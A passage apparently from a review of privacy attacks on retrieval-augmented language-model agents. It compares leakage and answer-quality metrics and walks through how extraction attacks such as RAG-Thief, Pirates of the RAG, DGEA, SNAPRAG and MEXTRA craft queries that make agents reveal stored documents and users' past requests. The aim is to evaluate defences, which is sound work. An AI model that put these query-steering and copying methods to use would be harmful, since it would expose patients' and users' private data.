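On Mini-Wikipedia, the choice of measure even changes which attack ranks as worse. SNAPRAG copied 506 chunks and covered 515, while RAGCrawler copied only ten but covered 639. An operator who chose a defence by the recovery rate would prepare for SNAPRAG and might leave the system open to RAGCrawler, which reached more of the collection.

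The comparison is not completely even, because Coşğun and colleagues used different definitions of a useful answer. For explicit attacks, an answer counted if the software could extract at least one chunk from it. For RAGCrawler, an answer counted if the program itself judged it valid. A coverage rate from one paper is also a poor guide to the rate in another. The TREC-COVID and SciDocs agents followed the set-up of Yao, Zhang and colleagues, who had reported coverage of 49.4% and 66.1% with the same generator and embedding model. The rates in the newer test are 24 and 18 points higher, possibly because the papers sampled different documents from the two collections.

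### What coverage overstates

Coverage counts a chunk in full as soon as the system retrieves it for a useful query, even if the answer uses none of it. When the clinic's patient asked about ibuprofen, the retriever selected the exchange about painkillers and the one about salt. The reply contained nothing about salt, but coverage would still count both exchanges as leaked.

The problem grows with the number of chunks per query. When Yao, Zhang and colleagues raised this number from 5 to 20 in a test on TREC-COVID, RAGCrawler's coverage after 1,000 queries rose from roughly 28% to over 60%. Some of that increase is probably real leakage, since a longer prompt gives the generator more private text to draw on. But an answer of normal length can't pass on four times as much detail just because the prompt contains four times as many chunks.

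The substitute systems provide a test of whether high coverage leads to useful stolen knowledge. The table shows coverage alongside the share of questions each substitute answered, for attacks on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 generator.

| Collection | IKEA: coverage | IKEA: questions answered | RAGCrawler: coverage | RAGCrawler: questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-COVID | 16.1% | 22.5% | 49.4% | 38.4% |
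| SciDocs | 51.3% | 1.8% | 66.1% | 38.1% |
| NFCorpus | 50.3% | 42.2% | 79.7% | 52.6% |

IKEA covered about half of both SciDocs and NFCorpus, but its substitute answered only 1.8% of the questions about SciDocs, compared with 42.2% of those about NFCorpus. Yao, Zhang and colleagues attribute the SciDocs result to IKEA's theft being concentrated in a limited region of the collection. The retrieved papers may also have had little influence on IKEA's answers, which may have been general statements the model could have made without them. Coverage can't distinguish between these explanations.

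Wang, Qu and colleagues tested how much retrieval changed the answers. They asked a system the same 256 questions with and without the knowledge base, and compared both sets of answers with the stored documents. On medical dialogues, the embedding similarity was 0.71 with retrieval and 0.58 without. On a collection about Pokémon, it was 0.66 and 0.58. ROUGE-L more than doubled with retrieval, from 0.11 to 0.28 on the medical data and from 0.13 to 0.27 on Pokémon. The answers did carry information from the documents, but much of the similarity in meaning came from knowledge the model already had.

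Implicit attacks can also extract text that the model cannot have memorised. IKEA still worked on BBC articles from June 2025, which were published after the training cutoffs of both the target's model and the attacker's model. Its answers had an embedding similarity of 0.70 to the retrieved articles.

A fair estimate of an implicit attack's success lies between the recovery rate, which leaves out nearly everything such an attack obtains, and coverage, which includes chunks that contributed little or nothing to the answers.

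### Is a paraphrase a reconstruction?

Xie and colleagues left implicit attacks out of their main tests because they count only a faithful copy as reconstruction. They think losing detail in a paraphrase is especially serious for literary works and technical documents, where an attacker can't check a summary without the original. They see paraphrases mainly as a way to start an explicit attack, since a rough idea of the contents helps an attacker write the first queries. They also call asking for facts one at a time "extremely inefficient" for copying a whole collection.

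The argument is plainly right for a novel, because readers want the author's words. The substitute systems also give it some support for other collections. Those built by RAGCrawler left between 47% and 62% of the questions unanswered. Wang, Qu and colleagues built a substitute from the answers that IKEA obtained about Pokémon despite filters on its queries. This substitute was useful but far from a replacement for the original system. It answered 43% of multiple-choice questions correctly, whereas the original, with the same filters, answered 92% correctly in a separate test.

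A medical test, in which the systems had to name a patient's condition from a description of the symptoms, gave a different result. The original was correct in 41% of cases and IKEA's substitute in 38%. Substitutes built from three explicit attacks were correct in between 5% and 17%, although the target's filters had blocked most of what those attacks tried to copy. The small gap between the original and IKEA's substitute shows that a substitute can nearly match the original at a real task without copies of its chunks. But even the original was wrong more often than right, so the gap doesn't prove that IKEA's substitute would do as well on a harder medical task.

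The claim about inefficiency is harder to defend. RAGCrawler covered 70% of 1,000 medical dialogues in 568 queries, while Xie and colleagues allowed explicit attackers 1,500 attempts against only 500 chunks. Even if the amount stolen is considerably less than coverage suggests, ordinary questions are a practical way to take much of a collection's content.

The argument therefore depends on what makes the documents valuable. The recovery rate measures the loss that matters if the value lies in the wording, as with a novel or a carefully written manual. But for documents valued for their facts, such as a collection of treatments or software repairs, a low recovery rate is weak evidence that a rival can't use what has leaked.

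The argument fails altogether for personal data, because one leaked fact is enough to do harm. A patient whose HIV diagnosis becomes public is harmed even if the clinic's other 2,999 exchanges stay secret. Xie and colleagues do not claim that the argument covers such cases, since their stated goal excludes single facts.

### Counting private details instead of chunks

If single facts matter, it makes sense to count them. Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Backtracking for Privacy Protection in Large Language Models*, count private entities, which are pieces of personal information such as a name, age, address or occupation. Their system retrieves two documents per query, and they use three measures:

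- The average leakage ratio divides the number of private entities that an answer reveals by the number in the two retrieved documents, and averages the result over all queries.
- The attack success rate is the share of queries whose answers reveal at least one private entity.
- The complete leakage rate is the share of queries whose answers reveal every private entity in at least one of the two documents.

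Suppose two records are retrieved, each containing a name, an age and an occupation. An answer that reveals all three from one record and nothing from the other has a leakage ratio of 3/6, or 50%, and counts as complete leakage. An answer that reveals only the two names has a ratio of 2/6, or 33%, and is not complete leakage. Both count as successful attacks.

The three measures can differ widely for the same defence, so the average alone can mislead. Yao, Gu and colleagues sent 1,500 hostile queries to a system with a 7-billion-parameter generator. Without protection, the average leakage ratio was 93.3%. When software masked private entities in the finished answers, the ratio fell to 10.0% and the complete leakage rate to 5.5%, but 33.4% of the queries, or about 500, still revealed at least one private entity.

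These measures need documents with labelled private details. Most records in HealthCareMagic, a set of medical dialogues common in extraction research, contained no personal information, so Yao, Gu and colleagues built a collection of 5,000 medical and financial consultations, with an average of three private entities per query. A high recovery rate on data like HealthCareMagic shows that an attacker can copy text, but is weak evidence of how many patients the copying would expose.

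Counting entities has its own weaknesses. An exact search for "AI developer" misses an answer that says the person "writes machine-learning software for a living". The count gives an age and an occupation equal weight, although one may be harmless and the other may identify the person. The metric averages over queries, so an attacker who extracts the same patient's details 100 times scores as high as one who extracts the details of 100 patients. To measure the harm of a long attack, a researcher would also need to count the different people exposed and check whether the attacker can connect each detail to a person.

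### Leaks from an agent's memory and tools

An agent may also hold private text outside its document collection. Many agents keep a memory of past requests and responses, and retrieve similar ones as examples for each new request. The private text in this memory is what other users typed. A doctor's request for treatment advice, for example, may describe a patient's condition. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an insurer that obtains such requests and charges the patients more.

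Their attack, MEXTRA, is designed to recover these stored requests. They tested it on an agent that writes code to search electronic health records and on an agent that shops online. Each agent had 200 past requests in memory, and the attacker sent 30 prompts.

| | Health-record agent | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Past requests retrieved per prompt | 4 | 3 |
| Different requests retrieved in total | 55 | 27 |
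| Different requests extracted | 50 | 26 |
| Share of the memory extracted | 25% | 13% |
| Prompts that extracted every retrieved request | 83% | 87% |

The agents leaked nearly everything they retrieved, and the attack was limited mainly because they often retrieved the same requests again. Thirty prompts, each retrieving four stored requests, could have exposed 120 different requests from the health-record agent, but it retrieved only 55 different ones. Wang, He and colleagues divide the number of requests extracted by the maximum possible, which gives an efficiency of 0.42 for this agent and 0.29 for the shopping agent.

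As with document collections, the number and share extracted can move in opposite directions. When the health-record agent had 50 past requests in memory, the attack extracted 31 of them, or 62%. With 500 in memory, it extracted 59, or 12%. The larger memory leaked almost twice as many requests, even though the lower percentage makes it look safer.

The number of requests extracted also depended heavily on how the agent searched its memory. The health-record agent normally looks for past requests with similar spelling and length, and the attack extracted 50 of the 200 requests. When Wang, He and colleagues made the agent compare embeddings instead, the attack extracted between 19 and 27, depending on the embedding model.

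Tests of such agents have to cover their actions as well as their written replies. The shopping agent searches and clicks, so stolen requests can appear in a website's search box without appearing in any message to the user.

When the language model retrieves private text through a tool, as in the systems that Zang and colleagues attacked, the natural unit to count is the record the tool returns. The model writes the search terms, so the researcher needs the tool's logs to know what each query exposed. Two different questions may lead to the same search and expose the same record, in which case counting queries would overstate how much the attacker learned.

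## BERTScore and other measures of answer quality

An agent that refuses every question leaks nothing, so a low recovery rate is only desirable if the answers remain useful. Xie and colleagues measure usefulness mainly with BERTScore, which compares an agent's answer with an example of a good answer, called the reference answer.

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) developed BERTScore for machine translation and image captions, to fix a weakness of scores that count shared words. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", two such scores rate "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second matches its meaning.

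### How BERTScore works

The software first splits both texts into tokens. A language model such as BERT or RoBERTa then computes an embedding for each token, whereas the retriever's model computes one for a whole chunk. The token embeddings are contextual, meaning they depend on the surrounding words, so "cold" has different embeddings in "cold weather" and "a bad cold".

Next, the software calculates the cosine similarity between every token in the reference and every token in the answer. Suppose the reference, written by the clinic's doctor, is "Ask your doctor first" and the agent answers "Consult a physician". The table uses invented similarities and treats each word as one token.

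| Reference | consult | a | physician | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| your | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| doctor | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| first | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Best match | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 | |

Each token gets the score of its best match in the other text, and several tokens may share the same match. If the answer has $m$ tokens, the reference has $n$, and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between reference token $i$ and answer token $j$, then

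$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}s_{ij}\qquad P=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\max_{i}s_{ij}$$

Recall, $R$, is 0.68, the average of the best matches for the four reference words. Precision, $P$, is 0.77, the average for the three answer words. F1 combines them with the same formula as ROUGE-L and is 0.72. ROUGE-L would be 0, because the texts have no word in common. Recall is lowered because the answer has nothing close to "first". Adding an unrelated sentence to the answer would lower precision.

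Zhang and colleagues recommend F1, which did reliably well in their translation tests. But in their test on image captions, recall correlated with human judgements at 0.89, compared with only 0.32 for F1.

There are two optional steps. The first gives rare words more weight, on the theory that "doctor" matters more than "your". The weight of a token $w$ is its inverse document frequency:

$$\mathrm{idf}(w)=-\log\frac{\text{number of references containing }w}{\text{number of references}}$$

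If "doctor" had three times the weight of every other word in the example, recall would rise from 0.68 to 0.75. In the translation tests, such weights helped a little or not at all.

The second optional step, baseline rescaling, spreads the scores out. Even unrelated sentences get high raw scores from some models. *Rescaling BERTScore with Baselines*, a note by the score's developers, explains that raw scores from the large version of RoBERTa often lie between 0.85 and 0.95. The developers therefore pair up random sentences, take their average score as a baseline $b$, and calculate

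$$\hat{F}=\frac{F-b}{1-b}$$

Rescaling BERTScore turns a score equal to the baseline into 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. It lowered the average for one set of translations from 0.9311 to 0.5758, but it doesn't change which system ranks higher.

### What a score of 0.517 means

With no defence, agent A scored 0.517 in the tests by Xie and colleagues. This is an average similarity on a scale that depends on the software's settings, so it does not mean that 51.7% of the answers were correct or that each answer was about half right.

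PyPI's *BERTScore*, the download page for the developers' software, gives an example in which the same texts score 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after. These figures imply that the baseline, the average score for random sentences, is about 0.83 for the default English model, RoBERTa-large. A raw score of 0.517 from that model would be far below this baseline, which is implausible for an agent that answers medical questions. The 0.517 could be a rescaled score, equivalent to about 0.92 before rescaling, or a raw score from a different model.

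Xie and colleagues do not give enough detail to settle this. In a footnote, they explain that the reference is a human expert's answer and describe the matching of "BERT" embeddings. They don't name the exact model or layer, and they don't say whether they used rarity weights or rescaling, or whether the figure is precision, recall or F1. They also don't give the number of benign queries (queries from ordinary users) or a margin of error for the scores, although they give margins for their recovery rates. BERTScore's PyPI page advises researchers to publish a short code that records the settings, but even one sentence would be enough. *MedRECT* (2025), a test of error correction in clinical texts, names its model and states that the scores are F1 without rescaling.

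The missing settings make comparisons between papers unreliable. *Integrating UMLS Knowledge into Large Language Models for Medical Question Answering* (2023) reports F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.83 for medical answers. If those are raw scores from RoBERTa-large, rescaling would turn them into roughly zero, and 0.517 could be a much better result. Rescaling also enlarges differences, so a drop of 0.03 on the rescaled scale is only about 0.005 on the raw one.

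Even with the same settings, scores for different questions are hard to compare because they depend on the references. Agent C has the smallest generator of the three main agents but the highest score, 0.654, while agent B scored 0.473. Perhaps the experts' answers to the biomedical questions have more predictable wording. *MORQA* (2025), a study with 16,041 expert judgements of medical answers, found that experts' reference answers showed little agreement with each other on automatic scores, and that GPT-4o's answers often scored higher. A low score can therefore mean only that an answer is worded differently from one doctor's.

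The safest use of the score is to compare the same agent on the same questions, with and without a defence. Xie and colleagues' defence, CanaryRAG, lowered agent A's score by 0.002. Such a small change probably doesn't matter to users, but without a margin of error, readers can't tell whether it is due to chance.

### Similarity to an expert or to the undefended agent

A researcher could also use the undefended agent's answer as the reference. This would measure how much the defence changes the answers, not how good they are. If the undefended agent wrongly tells the clinic's patient that ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril, a defended agent that repeats the mistake would score close to 1, and one that corrects it would score lower. The corrected answer should score higher if the doctor's answer is the reference.

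Still, the second comparison needs no experts and can reveal changes that don't show up in an average. A defence might improve half the answers and damage the other half, leaving the average similarity to the experts' answers unchanged at 0.517.

The comparison must allow for chance, because many agents word their answers differently each time. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) calculates BERTScore both against medically validated answers and between a model's own repeated answers to the same question. The second score would be a good baseline for judging defences. If defended and undefended answers are as similar as two undefended answers to the same question, the defence has had no measurable effect on them.

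### Five hard cases

We can roughly predict from the formula how the score behaves when an answer matches the reference in wording but not in facts, or in facts but not in wording. Suppose the reference is "Take one 5 mg tablet a day, and do not take ibuprofen without asking your doctor."

| Agent's answer | Quality | Likely BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| The same, but with "you can take ibuprofen" | Dangerous | High, because nearly every token has an exact match |
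| The same, but with "50 mg" | Dangerous | Very high, because only the number changes |
| "Swallow a single 5 mg pill daily and check with a physician before using ibuprofen" | Good | Lower than for the two dangerous answers |
| "I can't help with that" | Useless | Low, but well above 0 without rescaling |
| "5 mg daily, no ibuprofen for now" | Enough for many patients | Reduced by low recall |

In the wrong-dose example, if 19 of 20 tokens match perfectly and the wrong number has a similarity of 0.6 to the right one, precision and recall are both 0.98. In practice, the wrong number would also slightly change the embeddings of nearby words, but the score would still be high.

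A language model that grades the content of an answer can detect reversed claims. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) gave language models the abstracts of medical studies, asked for an overall conclusion, and compared it with the conclusion of a published review. It then repeated the test with the factual claims in the abstracts reversed, and the models wrote false conclusions based on them. A panel of three other language models graded the conclusions from 0 to 5, and Gemini Flash 2.5's average fell from 3.16 to 1.01. Judging by its formula, BERTScore would fall much less, because a conclusion can keep most of its wording when its claims are reversed.

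Changes in word order cause similar problems. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on pairs such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". It gives a randomly chosen true paraphrase a higher score than a randomly chosen false one about 69% of the time, compared with 54% for ROUGE-L and 50% for guessing.

A refusal clearly lowers the score for a single answer but may barely change an average. If a defence refuses 1% of ordinary questions and each refusal scores 0, an average of 0.517 falls by only 0.005, even though one patient in 100 gets no answer.

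RoBERTa and BERT can process only 510 tokens at a time, and the BERTScore software cuts off anything beyond that, according to its PyPI page. A dangerous final paragraph past that limit would not affect the score.

### Agreement with human judgement

BERTScore's rankings of systems agree fairly well with human rankings. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025), in *Automated Evaluation can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, collected 2,800 answers from 28 systems to patients' questions about their time in hospital. Three medical students judged each answer. With clinicians' answers as the reference, BERTScore's ranking of the systems had a Kendall correlation of 0.56 with the human ranking for how well they answered the questions, the highest of any automatic score tested. Apart from ties, the two rankings agreed on about 78% of pairs of systems. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation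 for Health Documents* (2025) also found that BERTScore followed average human scores better than ROUGE did.

Soni and Demner-Fushman, like earlier researchers, found weaker agreement on individual answers than on whole systems. This supports using BERTScore to compare defences, because each defence produces a different system, whose score is averaged over many questions. But the 28 systems in their study were separate designs, while a defence may change one agent's score by only a few thousandths. The 78% agreement rate across all pairs is therefore weak evidence of agreement on nearly tied pairs.

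Other medical researchers trust BERTScore less. *MedHELM* (2025), a large set of medical tests for language models, keeps it as a secondary measure because its agreement with clinicians is limited. In *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026), BERTScore had a correlation of 0.80 with human judgements across models, compared with 0.98 for a language model that judged whether the answers were correct. A correlation of 0.80 is respectable, but the comparison suggests that judging correctness directly is better when the facts matter most.

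### Other measures

Li and colleagues used such a judge to test their defence, RAGFort. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether each answer agreed with the correct answer in meaning and in fact, and reported the percentage that did. This accuracy score is easier to interpret than BERTScore, and a capable judge should notice a missing "not" or a wrong dose.

But a judge can be too lenient or too strict. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five candidate judges with physicians on 6,853 decisions about whether an answer met a given criterion. GPT-5 marked criteria as met nearly 19 percentage points less often than the physicians did. The larger open models were too lenient. They agreed almost perfectly with physicians on criteria that an answer met, but missed many failures. A lenient judge is a serious problem in a test of defences because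 it would overlook the errors that a defence introduces.

Physicians also disagree with each other. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether answers were correct, and their average agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Strong language models came close to the physicians' level of agreement but showed some bias as evaluators. *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion, since a judge that is reliable on one may be poor on another.

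Accuracy and BERTScore both assess only the finished answer, so they can miss damage to retrieval. Retrieval recall measures this damage directly, as the share of relevant chunks that the retriever finds. A defence that filters or reorganises the knowledge base may lose the chunk that a patient needs, but a strong generator can often answer from its training instead. In the tests by Ha and colleagues, Gemini Flash 2.5 scored 2.90 out of 5 without any abstracts and 3.16 with all the right ones. A defence that removed every document would have lowered this model's score by only 0.26 points. The loss would probably be much larger on private documents that the model has never seen, so tests on public medical text may understate the harm that defences do.

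Each measure detects a different kind of damage:

| Measure | Damage it detects | Damage it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore against an expert's answer | Large changes in content or wording | Wrong doses and negations |
| Accuracy judged by a language model | Contradictions and missing facts | Errors that the judge also makes |
| Task success, such as naming the right illness | Answers that lead to the wrong result | Poor explanations of a right result |
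| Retrieval recall | Loss of relevant chunks | Mistakes by the generator |
| False-alarm rate on benign queries | Ordinary users whom the defence blocks | Worse answers for everyone else |
| Delay | Longer waits for an answer | Any change in content |

Xie and colleagues report false alarms and delay as well as BERTScore. These measures suit CanaryRAG, which stops suspicious answers and otherwise adds only random strings to the retrieved text. They would be a weaker test of a defence that rewrites the documents, because rewriting can introduce small factual errors that they may miss. Judging the accuracy of the answers would suit that case better.

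### When similarity means both quality and leakage

A RAG answer's similarity to its source can count as quality or as leakage, because good answers and leaks both stay close to the source.

In the study by Soni and Demner-Fushman, the relation between BERTScore and system quality depended on the reference text. BERTScore rose with quality when answers were compared with the clinicians' answers, but the relation was negative when they were compared with the relevant sentences of the patient's own hospital notes. Systems that stayed closer to the notes thus tended to answer the questions less well. However, similarity to the notes, as measured by one word-overlap score, had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.66 with human judgements of whether the answers used the evidence.

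Xie and colleagues use BERTScore to measure answer quality, while Li and colleagues allow it in their recovery test, with a threshold of 0.85. The settings matter even more in that test. A raw RoBERTa-large score of 0.85 is barely above the average for random sentence pairs, so almost any output could pass. If the scores are rescaled, the same threshold corresponds to a raw score of about 0.97, and many close paraphrases would probably fail.

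The reference answer may also be part of the private text. Li and colleagues store each medical question and its answer as one chunk, and they build their test questions from the same dataset. If the knowledge base contains the correct answer, an agent that copies the chunk gets a perfect accuracy score. A defence that makes the agent paraphrase could then lower the score without making the answer worse for the patient, especially if the researcher measures quality by similarity. Xie and colleagues do not say where their benign queries come from, so their scores may have the same bias.

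Both groups avoid the direct conflict by measuring quality on benign queries and leakage on attack queries. Two quoted sentences then count only towards quality when a patient receives them, and only towards leakage when an attacker collects them. This works well for explicit attacks, because ordinary patients don't ask an agent to repeat all its retrieved text.

It works badly for implicit attacks, because the attacker may send exactly the same query as a patient and get exactly the same answer. The researcher would want that answer to be as informative as possible in the quality test but to reveal as little as possible in the leakage test, and no defence that looks at one query at a time can achieve both.

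Testing quality and leakage separately also misses private details in answers to ordinary questions. In *MedPriv-Bench*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured both on the same answers. They added invented private facts to published case reports and wrote medical questions that a model could answer better by using those facts. One patient, for example, lives in a car and has no fridge for injections. An answer that mentions the car reveals this private detail, while one that recommends "proper medication storage" gives similar help without doing so.

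GPT-5-nano scored 4.89 out of 5 for usefulness on 738 such questions, but 70% of its answers revealed at least one private fact. The model would have seemed nearly perfect if the test had measured only quality. Whether a disclosure does harm depends on who is asking, since the patient's own nurse may need to know about the car but another user should not.

Guan and colleagues reduced these leaks with little loss of usefulness by limiting answer length. With only an instruction to protect privacy, GPT-5-nano leaked in 54.6% of its answers. Adding a 100-word limit lowered the rate to 14.8%, and usefulness fell from 4.88 to 4.53. The true reduction may be larger, because their automatic leak detector missed many leaks in this model's long answers. They scored usefulness by a list of points that a good answer should cover, so a short answer could still score well. BERTScore against a long reference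 would probably have made the word limit seem more harmful to answer quality.

A set of benign queries can also leave out requests from honest users who need exact wording, such as a nurse who asks for the text of the clinic's dosing protocol. Staff often need to quote internal documents like this one, although Xie and colleagues argue that legitimate word-for-word quotation usually concerns public documents, such as laws, which need no protection. A defence that blocks copying would fail these users. Unless the researcher included such requests in the test, neither the defence's BERTScore nor its false-alarm rate would show the failure.

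## What "worst case" means in an extraction test

When Xie and colleagues compare the privacy and answer quality of several defences, they say that they tested them in a "worst-case attack setting". An operator might think this means that no attacker could recover more, but the term has at least four possible meanings in an extraction test:

- The researcher ran several attacks and reports the one that recovered the most.
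- The attacker started with helpful knowledge, such as the subject of the documents.
- Nobody blocked the attacker after the defence detected an attack.
- No possible attack could recover more.

Published tests establish the first three at most. Researchers can only run attacks that somebody has already thought of, so the highest recovery rate in a test is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. If $T$ is the set of attacks in the test and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all possible attacks within the same query budget, then for any defence $d$

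$$\max_{a\in T}\mathrm{CRR}(a,d)\le\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\mathrm{CRR}(a,d)$$

If the measured rate is 2%, the true worst case could therefore be 2% or 90%. Proving an upper limit would need a mathematical guarantee, like the one differential privacy offers for individual records.

### The protocol behind the CanaryRAG results

Xie and colleagues ran two attack programs, RAG-Thief and Pirates of the RAG, on their three 500-chunk agents, with up to 1,500 attempts each. Both programs started with ten randomly generated prompts on the agent's subject.

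The starting prompts made a large difference. Without them, the attacks recovered nothing from any agent protected by CanaryRAG, and in some cases almost nothing from agents that summarised the retrieved passages. With them, RAG-Thief recovered 44 of agent B's chunks (8.8%) despite CanaryRAG, and Pirates recovered between 43% and 76% of the chunks from the three agents that used summaries. This is probably because both programs write new queries from stolen text, so they have nothing to work from if their first queries recover nothing. A recovery rate of zero may therefore mean only that the attack never got started. Real attackers could easily write starting prompts, because the subject of a public chatbot is rarely secret.

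Xie and colleagues also let the attacker continue after every detection and counted everything that got through. CanaryRAG cuts off an answer when it detects copying, and an operator could then block the user. They say that blocking would bring the recovery rate to "almost zero", which is plausible for a single account, but they give no measured rate with blocking, and an attacker could open new accounts. Letting the attack continue disadvantages only CanaryRAG, because the other defences in the comparison do not detect attackers and so would give the operator no reason to block them.

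Measured leakage depends on the choice of attack even with no defence. On agent A, which holds the ChatDoctor conversations, leakage was 73.4% under RAG-Thief and 97.4% under Pirates, so a researcher who ran only RAG-Thief would have underestimated it by 24 percentage points.

The strongest attack on an undefended agent isn't always the strongest on a defended one. With CanaryRAG protecting agent A, RAG-Thief recovered 2.4% of chunks and Pirates 1.6%. The comparison of privacy and answer quality uses the Pirates result for every defence, so it lists CanaryRAG at 1.6% instead of the worse 2.4%. That difference is four chunks and is within the margins of error. On agent B, however, the choice of attack reverses the order of two defences. RAGFort leaked less than summarisation against Pirates (42.4% versus 67.0%) but more against RAG-Thief (37.0% versus 10.4%). A researcher therefore has to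 look for the strongest attack on each defence separately.

### How the attacks look for unseen chunks

The main explicit attacks all combine a copying command with text that steers the retriever, and they differ mostly in how they choose that text.

Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi introduced the dynamic greedy embedding attack (DGEA) in 2024. It searches for a point far from the embeddings of the chunks already stolen, then for a text whose embedding is close to that point. In its original form, the attack requires the attacker to know the agent's embedding model, which outsiders usually don't.

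Di Maio and colleagues tested DGEA with and without that knowledge. Without it, the recovery rate after 300 attacks fell from 37.6% to 25.1% on medical dialogues and from 14.6% to 3.3% on encyclopaedia text. They also changed the agent's generator between the two tests, so the missing knowledge may explain only part of the drop. DGEA also took more than 18 minutes on average to write one query for the medical agent, compared with 13 seconds for Pirates.

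RAG-Thief, the program by Jiang and colleagues, needs no knowledge of the agent's models or documents. A small language model reads a stolen chunk and writes text that might come before or after it. If this text resembles the real neighbouring chunk, the retriever is likely to find that chunk. Every ten rounds, the program also sends one query on an unrelated subject.

This method suits continuous text. RAG-Thief recovered 76% to 78% of the opening chapters of *Harry Potter*, but only 60% to 63% of medical dialogues and emails, where one record is little help in predicting the next. Knowing the subject in advance raised its recovery rate by only two to five percentage points, evidently because an attack that learns from stolen text can infer the subject. The same knowledge raised DGEA's rate by four to 12 points. The attack by Qi, Zhang and colleagues, which doesn't learn from its results,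 gained more than 20 points on *Harry Potter*.

Pirates of the RAG follows topics instead of neighbouring passages. Di Maio and colleagues start the attack with a single common word. The attack takes keywords from each stolen chunk and scores them. It then picks three keywords at random, favouring high scores, and a small language model writes a text about them. When an answer contains chunks already stolen, the attack lowers the scores of the keywords most similar to those chunks. A new keyword starts at the highest score then in use, so one found late, after most scores have fallen, gets few chances. The attack stops when every score is zero.

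*ALDEN* (Lyu, He and colleagues, 2026) adds an estimate of how much of the collection each topic takes up. Its program groups the keywords from stolen text into clusters and treats a large cluster as a sign of a common topic. Each new query combines a common topic with others that are as different from it, and from each other, as possible. The program also favours queries that share few topics with earlier ones. In one test on medical dialogues, the topic estimate alone recovered 461 different chunks, the search for variety alone recovered 450, and the two together recovered 574.

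SNAPRAG, by Coşğun and colleagues, turns each stolen chunk into up to six new queries. It makes each query by replacing pieces of the chunk until the text's embedding, computed with the attacker's own model, has moved away from the original. It places the queries at different distances from the original and pushes each one away from those before it. It sends the most distant queries first because they are the most likely to reach a new part of the collection.

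| Attack | What it needs to know | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGEA | The agent's embedding model | 1,000 chunks per agent, 300 attacks (by Di Maio and colleagues) | 14.6% to 37.6% of chunks |
| RAG-Thief | Nothing | 100 chunks per collection, 200 queries | 60% to 78% of chunks |
| Pirates of the RAG | Nothing | 1,000 chunks per agent, 4,305 to 9,805 attacks | 78.8% to 95.8% of chunks |
| ALDEN | Nothing | Medical dialogues, 250 queries | 594 to 688 different chunks |
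| SNAPRAG | Nothing | 1,000 chunks per agent, 1,000 or 2,000 queries | 68.5% to 96.9% of chunks |

The ALDEN result is the hardest to interpret. Lyu and colleagues count leaked chunks but do not give the share of the collection they represent. They report up to 1,714 for ALDEN, compared with 419 to 475 different chunks for Pirates in the same test. ALDEN therefore seems clearly better, but the size of its lead is uncertain because 250 queries that each retrieve three chunks can retrieve at most 750, counting repeats. Either a "query" can involve several requests or a "chunk" can be part of a stored passage.

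The ranking of the attacks also changes from one agent to another. Pirates beat RAG-Thief on all three undefended agents in the tests by Xie and colleagues. When Coşğun and colleagues ran both attacks for 1,000 queries, RAG-Thief copied 84.0% of a collection of Covid-19 papers and Pirates copied 51.9%. On SciDocs, another collection of scientific papers, the rates were 77.0% and 41.7%. Coşğun and colleagues limited Pirates to one copying command because trying several would have used up its query budget, which may partly explain its lower rates.

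### How close are these attacks to the best possible one?

Lyu and colleagues try to answer this question with what they call an oracle test. They gave ALDEN the true distribution of topics in place of its own estimate, and it recovered only slightly more. The test measures only how much ALDEN loses by estimating the topics imperfectly, though they present the result as evidence that ALDEN is near its upper bound. An attack that used the same knowledge better, or searched by a different method, could still recover much more.

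Coşğun and colleagues showed that combining parts of two existing attacks can produce a stronger one. They kept the search method of Pirates but used SNAPRAG's copying command and its software for finding chunks in the answers. On Mini-Wikipedia, the combination copied half the collection in 855 queries, compared with 1,671 for the original Pirates and 942 for SNAPRAG. The combination performed much worse on Neural Bridge, a collection of mixed subjects, where it hadn't copied half the chunks after 10,000 queries, while the original Pirates had done so after 798.

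Researchers have tested only a few such combinations. Qi and colleagues point out that most attacks choose the steering text and the command separately, although both affect how much the attacker gets. An attack that chose them together might do better than any in the table.

### Why each query yields less than the last

Returns diminish in an extraction attack because it is a coverage problem, in which repeated chunks add nothing. Suppose each query retrieved $k$ chunks at random from a collection of $N$. After $T$ queries, the expected share that the attacker has seen at least once would be

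$$C(T)=1-\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)^{T}$$

The next query would then add $k(1-C)$ new chunks on average. If each query returns five chunks, the first query adds five new chunks, but a query sent when the attacker already has 90% of the collection adds only half a new chunk on average.

Real retrieval is less even. Some chunks are close to many queries and keep coming back, while others appear only when a query is about exactly their subject. If chunk $i$ has a probability $p_i$ of appearing in any one retrieval, the expected coverage is

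$$C(T)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^{T}\right]$$

Chunks with a very small $p_i$ can stay hidden for thousands of queries. The search methods above are all meant to raise $p_i$ for chunks the attacker hasn't seen.

The random model is a useful comparison for SNAPRAG. The table shows how many queries it takes to obtain half of a 1,000-chunk collection if no chunk is returned twice, if retrieval is random, and in the tests by Coşğun and colleagues.

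| Knowledge base | Chunks per query | No repeats | Random retrieval | SNAPRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-BioASQ | 3 | 167 | 231 | 997 |
| Mini-Wikipedia | 5 | 100 | 139 | 942 |
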